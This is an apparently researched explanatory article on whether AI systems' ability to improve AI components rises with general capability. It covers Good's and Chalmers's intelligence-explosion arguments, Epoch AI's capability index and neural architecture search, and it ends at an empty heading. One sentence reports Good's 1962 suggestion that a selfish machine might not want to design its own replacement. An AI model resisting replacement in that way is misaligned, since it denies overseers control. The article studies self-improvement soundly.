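# Does an AI system's ability to improve its own components grow with its general capability?

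## What does it mean for AI to improve AI components, and why expect general ability to matter?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has parts that engineers can improve separately, such as the design of its neural network, the procedure that trains the network, and the program that wraps around it. AI has done some of this work for several years. Researchers use search programs to find better network designs, and companies that build language models use those models to write and test code for the next ones. It is much less clear whether an AI gets better at this work as its general ability grows. If it does, each generation of AI could help more with its successor than the previous generation did, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Otherwise, a narrow tool might do the job just as well, and scores on general tests would be a poor guide to how fast AI improves AI.

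### Networks, agents and components

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers, which a series of layers multiplies by the weights and combines to produce an answer. The network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, a formula measures how wrong the answer was, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over many examples turns a network with random weights into a useful one.

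A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and large ones can write code and reason in words. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes a model from an agent. A model becomes an agent when, instead of being called once, it runs in a loop with tools and memory. In the loop, it observes the current state, acts (for instance by running code), looks at the result and continues until it meets a stopping condition. The instructions, tools, memory and control code around the model form its scaffold, which Chen and colleagues call a harness.

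A component is any part of an AI system that someone can improve and test separately. A simple example is an image classifier, which takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "lorry". A designer can change its architecture, its training procedure or the pictures it trains on, then count how many unfamiliar pictures it labels correctly. Another example is a program that plays Go or chess. It typically combines a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search routine that looks several moves ahead, and the natural test is how often it beats a fixed opponent. Both tests produce a number fairly quickly and with few resources, which makes them convenient for experiments, but much of AI research has no such measure.

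Design skill is how much an AI can improve a component from a given starting point (the baseline) on a given budget. The definition has to include the budget because a weak designer with a thousand attempts may beat a better one with ten. If the number of attempts varies, a comparison measures spending as much as skill.

### Three readings of the question

General capability is an AI's overall ability across many kinds of tasks. Researchers usually estimate it by combining many tests into one score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the institute Epoch AI. The claim that design skill "scales with" general capability can mean at least three things.

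On the ordering reading, more capable systems improve components more. On the slope reading, each step up in capability buys a certain, predictable amount of extra improvement. On the dependence reading, design skill cannot exist without general capability. People slide between these claims easily, but the ordering can hold while the other two fail. Suppose three invented models each get the same budget to improve an image classifier that starts at 90% accuracy:

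| Invented model | General capability | Accuracy of the improved classifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a search program that can only try out network designs | 0 | 92.0% | 2.0 points |
| B: a language-model agent | 50 | 92.1% | 2.1 points |
| C: a stronger language-model agent | 100 | 95.0% | 5.0 points |

Capability and gain rank the three models in the same order. The slope is useless for prediction, because the accuracy gain rises by 0.1 points over the 50 points of capability between A and B, then by 2.9 points over the next 50. Gain does not require general capability, since A has none and still achieved 40% of C's gain.

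The readings also require different evidence. One clear counterexample would refute dependence. Testing ordering requires several models tested under equal conditions. Testing slope also requires a capability scale on which a step at the bottom means the same as a step at the top. Slope is the claim forecasters most want and the one with the least evidence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats "recursive improvement scaling laws", formulas that would predict how such improvement proceeds, as something researchers should still try to write down. An older forum post, *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, asked readers for any such law covering automated architecture search. Its author knew of none, nor of any automatically designed machine-learning method then in wide use.

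### The argument for a link

The best-known argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In an early version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby. People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

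Good's step from intelligence to design is sound because his definition guarantees it. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity must also beat them at design, which is one of those activities. But it doesn't establish anything about a machine that beats people at only half of all intellectual activities, or about whether a somewhat more capable model designs better than a somewhat less capable one. Good's argument therefore leaves open whether the ability to improve components grows with general capability before a machine surpasses people at everything.

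The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing premise in *The Singularity*. He rebuilt the argument step by step and found that its most crucial assumption was a "proportionality thesis", the thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In the terms above, this is a strong claim about the slope.

A formal version shows how much it demands. Let G measure some capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest value of G that system x is able to build into another system. The thesis requires that whenever system a has more of G than system b,

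G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose the human level of G is 1 and people can build a machine at 1.1. That machine has 1.1 times as much G as its makers, so by the inequality the best machine it can build has at least 1.1 times as much G as the best that people can build, or at least 1.21. The next can reach about 1.33, and at this rate G increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. This growth depends entirely on the inequality. If a 10% gain instead leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on (Chalmers's own illustration of diminishing returns), G levels off about 21% above the human level.

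Chalmers thought the thesis might fail in three ways. Returns might diminish, or intelligence might have an upper limit. The third possibility, which matters most for components, is that intelligence might not correlate well with design capacity, so that more intelligent systems "need not be better designers".

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing people. The difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet it seems to explain why Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. More generally, a 10% increase in the relevant capacities might produce intellectual breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%. There is also probably room for improvement above the human level, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the limit of what is possible.

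The Turing example is suggestive but weak evidence. It starts from a difference in design capacity and illustrates the value of that difference, without showing whether general intelligence produces it. Turing also differed from the average person in training, interests and colleagues. And as Chalmers acknowledges, it is "far from trivial" that measures which go together in humans will go together in artificial systems. His partial answer is that the correlation only needs to hold within one type of system that people can build, not across all possible systems. A clean trend within one family of language models would therefore be some evidence, even if a very different kind of search program didn't fit the trend.

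Chalmers observed that if the argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as the logarithm. Stretching or squeezing a scale changes every slope but preserves every ranking. A poor choice of scale therefore undermines the proportionality thesis without affecting the ordering reading.

Chalmers did not claim to have settled the matter. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to 26 commentaries on the paper, he called the thesis the key issue, said that the argument's success may depend largely on it, and expressed mild disappointment that none of the commentators had focused on it. The reply also includes a parody suggested by a teacher in a Berkeley audience. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train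 even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow, though nobody expects one. Chalmers argued that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and because the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good has to show that AI design differs from teaching in this respect, which is an empirical question. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

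### Design as a narrow skill

The main opposing view is that designing AI components requires a set of particular skills that specialised tools can supply. Eric Drexler set it out most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He divides AI research and development (AI R&D) into loosely coupled technical tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips, and writes that "none requires universal competence". Drexler could point to automated search programs from 2017 that had discovered better architectures and training algorithms for neural networks but could do nothing else.

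Parts of Chalmers's paper give this view some support. Chalmers showed that the argument for an explosion does not need general intelligence, because it works for any single capacity that amplifies itself. The paper suggests programming ability as an example. It also appeals to biological evolution, which produced human intelligence without any intelligence or forethought of its own. If blind variation and selection can design a brain given enough time, we have strong reason, even without experiments, to doubt that the ability to improve AI components depends on general ability. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so it leaves open how long such improvement would take without general intelligence.

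But Drexler conceded that automated search needs people to define the search space, meaning the set of designs the program may consider, and he expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". When a search program finds an excellent network within a well-chosen space, part of that success is therefore due to whoever chose the space. The two views probably differ mainly over whether choosing the space, noticing that the test is misleading and deciding what to try next are narrow skills or draw on broad knowledge and judgment. If they are narrow skills, specialised tools can eventually take over the whole job. If they draw on broad knowledge and judgment, general capability should matter more as the search space becomes looser, and hardly at all when a person has already fixed it.

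Drexler expected distinct systems for distinct services, but since 2019 language models have developed differently, and one general model now writes code, plans experiments and reads papers. That weakens the prediction about how engineers would organise the work, though not the point that a narrow tool can do some of it. It also suggests a more modest reason to expect general capability to matter, which is that a more general system can do more of the tasks in AI R&D even if it is no better than a specialist at any one of them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers and policy experts, divides these tasks roughly into engineering (writing and fixing code, monitoring experiments, assembling datasets) and science (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, making sense of unexpected results). It found that each new generation of models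 takes on tasks that previously required a person. This finding rests largely on what people inside AI companies described, and it concerns which tasks the models do, not how much better the resulting components are.

### Improving another system and improving oneself

When a language-model agent designs a better image classifier, the agent itself stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability, and that heavy use of AI in research does not by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining process.

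Feedback can also arise when a system helps build its successor, without rewriting its own code. Good's 1962 essay already distinguished self-improvement from designing a successor. It suggested that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but that people could get around this by letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers's argument requires only that each system build a better successor. Drexler went further and argued that self-modification is a poor default picture of how AI advances, since developers can pool data from many copies of a system, build an upgraded version centrally, and test it before release. Similarly, an AI company that uses its current model to help build the next one can create feedback between generations without changing the current model.

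The phrase "self-improvement" covers very different things. Chen and colleagues apply it to a model that revises its own draft, a model that trains on text it has generated, an agent that rewrites its scaffold, and systems that carry out AI research. Nearly all the work in their survey is what they call bounded, meaning that the system improves against a fixed test it cannot alter. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a related distinction, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises in three levels. A system may modify itself without getting better, as some computer viruses do. It may get better within a fixed method, as in neural architecture search, the automated search for network layouts. Or it may get better at improving itself, which no deployed system has convincingly achieved.

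Nearly all the evidence on whether design skill rises with general capability comes from an AI improving some other, usually much smaller, system. This is mostly because researchers can train a small classifier hundreds of times to compare several designers fairly, but can't do that with a frontier language model. A few research systems do edit themselves. *ReSI* (2026) lists STOP, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and then its own code; the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that repeatedly changes its code and checks each change against coding tests; and AIDE², in which each round edits the last accepted version of a research agent. Such systems typically change their scaffold, while the language model inside, which supplies most of the general capability, keeps its original weights.

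## How is general capability measured, and what does it predict?

To test whether stronger models are better designers, researchers need a measure of each model's strength. No single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can provide one for long. It can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% because it is much too hard for them, or near 100% because it is much too easy. Epoch AI points out that models improve so quickly that they spend very little time between these extremes. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, using 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

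### How the index works

Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and the slope determines how much higher for each extra point of capability.

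Suppose, with invented numbers, that benchmark P has a difficulty of 140, benchmark Q has a difficulty of 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model X was tested only on P and scored 73%. The formula gives 73% when C − D is 10, so X has a capability of 150. Model Y was tested only on Q and scored 50%, so its capability is 160. Y's capability is ten points higher than X's, even though its raw score is lower and the two models were never tested on the same benchmark. The comparison depends on knowing that Q is 20 points harder than P, which is estimated from models tested on both. For example, a model that scored 50% on P and 12% on Q would imply a gap of about 20 points.

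Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of benchmark results. Its method is Bayesian, meaning that it keeps a range of plausible values for each number, and it publishes the average with a 90% interval. The calculation doesn't use a model's release date, developer or training cost. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and places everything else relative to those two.

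Real benchmarks differ in slope. WeirdML, in which a model writes code to train small neural networks on unusual data, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has the same difficulty (145.4) but a slope of 0.21. An increase in general capability from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. An AI R&D benchmark would also have its own slope, so how steeply its scores rise with general capability would depend partly on the benchmark itself.

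### The leading models in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record, 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top later in November.

The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. The change coincides with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The trend since September 2024 implies a record of about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that interval. Bogaart and colleagues note that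 AI's contributions to AI R&D could produce a jump like Fable 5.2's, but that it is one data point.

Small gaps between models' scores deserve little weight. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported Epoch AI scores of 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5. By September both scores had risen and the gap had shrunk to less than a point, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. Larger gaps are more reliable. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October. For the ordering reading, a difference of several points is a reasonable basis for calling one model more capable than another.

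### Why one number fits so many tests

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this on 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. For each pair it calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The methods notes swap the last two figures and count 15 benchmarks. In either version a coding test agrees with a mathematics test nearly as well as with another coding test.)

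A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model scores high on it by doing well across the benchmarks.

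The second component was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. High scores on it reflected strong results on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and weak results on vision and very hard mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated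 on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

If the deep explanation is right, skill at improving AI components should rise with general capability even if developers don't train for it. If the contingent explanation is right, the two will still rise together as long as developers train their models for AI research, which they have an obvious reason to do, but the trend could fail for a kind of component that no one had trained for. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was absent from their training and checking whether the results follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the training data contained.

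### Correlations across years of progress

A high correlation can also arise because newer models are better overall. In a hypothetical set of three generations with three models each, every model beats all models from earlier generations at both coding and vision. Within each generation, however, the best coder ranks second at vision, the middle coder ranks last and the worst coder ranks first. The rank correlation between coding and vision is then +0.85 across all nine models, even though it is −0.5 within each generation.

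Epoch AI acknowledges the problem in its correlation study. Its results for one test range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Benchmarks that cover only models released close together might rank them differently. A finding that a 2026 model improves a classifier more than a 2023 model does is therefore not very informative, even if the correlation with the ECI is excellent. Comparisons between models from about the same time are more informative, but studies often have only a handful of those.

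Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate the eras. Krakauer borrowed the approach from research on human intelligence, where a single component typically explains 40–60% of the variation in test scores. Across 19 language models and five benchmarks it explained 90%. But when Krakauer took four of those benchmarks and analysed each period alone, the share fell over time:

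| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component | Average correlation between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

Krakauer interprets this as specialisation, in which reasoning models pulled ahead more on problems that need a long search for an answer than on recall. That may be right, but the last row rests on four models. With so few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The result is little more than a reason to doubt that the single dimension will stay as dominant as it was in 2023.

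The index can instead give each model several abilities. A refit with four (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests) predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the one-ability version. But it used results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, including that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before. General capability therefore probably has more than one dimension, but the available results are too sparse to identify the others without such assumptions.

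### How much the index reveals about AI R&D

Any link between the ECI and performance on AI R&D benchmarks exists partly because both measure coding ability. The benchmarks with large weights in the first principal component include Aider polyglot and SWE-bench Verified, which test programming, and WeirdML, which is itself a small piece of AI R&D. Skill at writing and fixing machine-learning code therefore raises a model's ECI and can also help it do well on an AI R&D benchmark.

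Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for particular fields, but these still overlap with its general index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the software-engineering and mathematics versions use subsets of the general index's benchmarks. They can show a model's relative strengths. For example, when Claude Opus 5 was released, it was two points behind Claude Fable 5 overall but tied with it on software engineering. But the scores can't show whether coding has improved faster than everything else, because Epoch AI rescales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

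No published study seems to compare each model's scores on a range of AI R&D benchmarks directly with its ECI. A good study would first recalculate each model's capability without the coding and machine-learning tests, then look for a relationship among models released within a few months of one another. Until someone does this, we can only infer the size of the link from separate experiments.

The nearest substitute is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI observed that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The relationship is regular enough that *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal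 ECI* used scores from Anthropic's version of the index to estimate time horizons for two Claude models. If the 5-point rule still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. However, design skill is about how much better the component is at the end, whereas the time horizon measures whether a model finishes a task, such as a day-long training project, even if the resulting classifier is mediocre.

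A high ECI also doesn't guarantee good work outside benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI. This is consistent with reading ECI as an ordering of models, because stronger models could still have done the tasks better than weaker ones. But nobody can tell from a model's score alone how useful it would be in a research organisation.

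### Whether a point is always worth the same

Interpreting the slope this way depends on equal steps meaning the same thing across the whole scale. Epoch AI says this is true of the ECI, at least in theory, so a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this equality comes from the formula, not the models. The logistic curve is a conventional choice. Other curves can also fit benchmark results, and changing the curve changes the distances between models. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, only the order of the models remains. According to the essay, swapping one reasonable curve for another would make little difference to the broad picture. The larger problem, it argues, is that people design benchmarks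 to separate the models available at the time, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models.

The essay applies this to the acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These newer tests separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, so some of the faster rise could reflect a tilt in the index towards what the new models were good at. The essay calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. Epoch AI found the same acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizons, but not in WeirdML. The exception is relevant here because WeirdML is the closest of these measures to improving a component. However, it is only one benchmark, and its shallow slope would make a change of pace harder to see.

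The same advance can look small or enormous depending on the scale. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 150 and 155 on the ECI, an ordinary gap between releases, but their time horizons were 293 and 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that upgrade added 426, more than all progress up to Opus 4.5. These figures illustrate Chalmers's point about rescaling. If Opus 4.6 improved an image classifier by one percentage point more than Opus 4.5 did, the return on capability would look respectable against the ECI and tiny against the time horizon, and neither description would be more correct.

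The slope reading still holds in a weaker form. A forecaster can plot design results against the ECI, fit a curve and use it to predict how the next model will do, as long as the relationship holds steady. A cook can likewise predict cooking times from the numbers on an oven dial without knowing the temperature. But the curve does not support claims that returns to capability are increasing or diminishing in themselves, and Chalmers's proportionality thesis needs a claim of that kind.

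### Programs that have no score

The ECI is almost no help in testing the dependence reading. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to appear on it, and neither a chess engine nor a program that only searches for network architectures can attempt any of the benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low while being very capable in their own field, and these programs are the extreme case. Entering them at zero would be wrong, because the scale has no true zero and a missing score is not a low one. Researchers therefore have to test the dependence reading directly, by giving such a program a component to improve.

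## Can a search program with no general ability design good vision models?

Neural architecture search comes closest to a clean test of whether design skill needs general capability. It uses a program that can't read, write code or hold a conversation to choose a neural network's layout. Between 2016 and 2019, such programs produced image classifiers that equalled or beat the best that people had designed, so the claim that design skill depends on general capability is, taken literally, false. It took longer to establish how much of the improvement came from the search itself, because people had chosen the set of designs the programs searched.

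### One cycle of a search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides the method into a search space of possible designs, a search method and an evaluation method. The search method decides which designs to try next. The evaluation method estimates how good each one is. The simplest way to do this is to train the network and test it on pictures it hasn't seen, which is reliable but takes a lot of computation.

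Most early work used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Image networks rely on convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture so that a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the modern field. For each layer, its search program chose the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and which earlier layers to connect. Even without the connections, that gives 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks.

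Their search method was a second neural network, called the controller. It was a small recurrent network, meaning one that works through a sequence step by step and carries an internal state forward. It had two layers of 35 units, which comes to roughly 20,000 weights, against 37 million in the best network it helped to design. One cycle went as follows:

1. The controller samples a filter height for the first layer, takes that choice as its next input, samples a width, and continues until it has specified a whole network.
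2. The program builds this "child" network with random weights and trains it on 45,000 pictures, going through all of them 50 times.
3. It measures the child's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures after each of the last five passes, takes the highest value and cubes it. The result is the reward, R.
4. It compares R with b, a running average from earlier designs, and shifts the controller's weights in proportion to (R − b) × ∇ log P. Here P is the probability that the controller gave to this design, and ∇ log P is the direction of change that raises log P fastest.

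Suppose b is 0.70. A child with 90% accuracy gets a reward of 0.729, which is above average, so the controller becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to it. A child with 85% accuracy gets 0.614, and those choices become less likely. Each update applies to all of a network's choices, so a bad filter size in a good network is reinforced too. The controller can distinguish good choices from bad ones only by averaging over thousands of networks. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 children, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs).

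The best network this process produced directly misclassified 4.47% of the test pictures. Zoph and Le then widened every layer by 40 filters, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The best comparable human design had an error of 3.74%, and a more elaborate version of it had 3.46%. With this manual change, the program's network performed about as well as expert designs on a small benchmark.

### From small pictures to ImageNet

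The more prestigious test was ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Searching on it directly would have taken too much computation. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, instead searched on CIFAR-10 for a small building block, or cell, and then stacked copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet. Their network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human design. It matched the best unpublished one with just over half the computation per picture. The search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, compared with 22,400 for the 2016 search.

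A simpler search method did about as well. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) dropped the controller and kept a population of 100 designs from the NASNet search space. The program repeatedly drew 25 of them at random, copied the most accurate, made one small random change to the copy, trained it, added it to the population and discarded the oldest member. After 20,000 designs and about a week on 450 GPUs, it had found AmoebaNet, which reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet after the researchers enlarged it. The program chose its changes at random, by rules that stayed fixed throughout, so it had even less that could be called ability than the controller did.

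*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) greatly improved the record for accuracy per unit of computation, but only part of the gain came from search. The search produced a small network, B0, with 77.1% accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard human design, had 76.0% and needed 11 times as much computation. Tan and Le then devised a rule for enlarging B0: each time the computing budget doubles, the network becomes about 1.2 times deeper and 1.1 times wider, and the input image becomes 1.15 times larger on each side. Applying the rule repeatedly led to B7, which reached 84.3% and matched the best existing network with 8.4 times fewer weights. The rule also improved networks that people had designed.

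The computation needed for a search fell even faster than accuracy rose. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that earlier programs trained each candidate network for hours, recorded its accuracy and threw the weights away. Their method, ENAS, treats every candidate as a path through one large network that contains all the options. Candidates that use the same operation share its weights, so a new candidate can start with weights from earlier ones that already work reasonably well. The program alternates between training these shared weights and training the controller, then retrains the winner from scratch. The whole search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, a more than thousandfold reduction in computation, and its network had a CIFAR-10 error of 2.89%, against 2.65% for a NASNet of similar size.

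### How well does random choice do?

A program can get good results without a good search method, so the natural control is to draw designs at random from the same space. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which draws one design and returns it, from random search, which draws many, tests them and keeps the best. Random sampling measures the quality of the space, and random search adds the benefit of trial and error. Any improvement a more sophisticated program makes over random search on the same budget comes from its search method.

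Before 2019 these controls were often weak. Li and Talwalkar noted that the ENAS comparison had used only one random design. The comparison for DARTS, a leading method that blends all the candidate operations and gradually adjusts the blend, had used 24. They gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS and tested two ways to use that time efficiently. The first, early stopping, trains many random designs briefly and continues with only the most promising quarter at each round, which let the program try more than 700 designs. The second uses weight sharing, as ENAS does, but picks every design at random. The table shows their results and the figures they collected for other methods.

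| Search method | Cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AmoebaNet) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Trained controller (NASNet) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS, rerun | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Trained controller with weight sharing (ENAS), rerun | 6 | 2.91% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Best of 24 random designs | 4 | 3.29% |

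NASNet and AmoebaNet come from a different search space, so the fair comparison is among the other five. DARTS beats random search with weight sharing by 0.07 points, which is less than the typical variation from retraining a single design. Random search also did slightly better in the run shown than its six-run average of 2.92%, so DARTS probably has a real but very small advantage. On a second benchmark, predicting text, random search beat DARTS in one run and lost to it in another.

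*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (Adam and Lorraine, 2019) investigated why the ENAS controller did no better than chance. The controller generated 100 designs, and its internal state at the end of each was the same, whatever choices it had made. In effect, it picked each part of the network without taking account of the parts it had already picked, so it couldn't learn which parts work well together. The trained controller did appear to choose better networks than an untrained one during the search, but Adam and Lorraine attribute this to weight sharing. A trained controller keeps choosing from a narrow range of designs, and the shared weights become well suited to that range.

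Many search methods had this problem. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight methods on five datasets and found that many struggled to significantly beat the average random design from their own search space. That average is easier to beat than random search, which selects the best of the random designs it tries. *Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021) tested DARTS on a practical problem, labelling aerial and satellite images, and found that random search performed about as well.

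There is also evidence that skill at searching matters. Zoph and colleagues found that their controller's best network beat the best from random search by more than one point on CIFAR-10, measured after a short training run. Real and colleagues ran evolution, a trained controller and random search five times each under identical conditions, and random search came last. Li and Talwalkar object that such comparisons train every random design in full, when stopping the weak ones early would let random search try many more. But early stopping doesn't make random search competitive everywhere. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search over 2,000 fully trained designs from a standard benchmark reached 93.66% on average, while the best design in that space reached 94.18%. A perfect search method would therefore have gained another half a point, so skill at searching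 helps, but not by much in spaces like these.

### The knowledge in the search space

Random search does well when good designs are common. The best of 700 random draws has a 99.9% chance of being in the top 1% of the space, however large the space is. If networks in the top 1% are almost as accurate as the very best, a clever search method can do only slightly better. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of about 1,000 papers, gives this explanation for the success of random search in highly engineered spaces. It adds that other work has found that random search performs poorly in large, varied ones.

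People had built the NASNet search space in a way that made good designs common. Every candidate is a stack of cells in an arrangement that the researchers fixed in advance, and they also chose how many cells to stack and how many filters to use. Within a cell, the program chose from 13 operations that Zoph and colleagues had picked because they appeared most often in published image networks. A random draw from this space therefore randomly arranges parts that experts had already found to work, within an overall structure they had also found to work. Zoph and colleagues called the search space their key contribution, and took the good performance of random search as a sign that they had built it well.

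The training recipe mattered as well. A small NASNet had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.41%, which fell to 2.65% when the researchers trained it with cutout, a human-invented technique that blanks out a patch of each training picture. That 0.76-point gain is larger than the gap in the table between DARTS and the best of 24 random designs. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* found more generally that training tricks had the dominant effect on reported accuracy, and that the hand-designed structure of the cells mattered more than the operations the search selected.

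If the knowledge is in the search space, a search program should do worse on problems that the space wasn't built for. Results collected in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) fit this fairly well. They cover ten varied tasks, including audio tagging and the analysis of heart signals. A version of DARTS beat a standard image network, which hadn't been adapted to the tasks, on seven of them, but it beat the design that experts had made for the task on only three. However, one of its losses to the expert designs was on ordinary image classification, where its search space should have helped.

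### Starting from arithmetic

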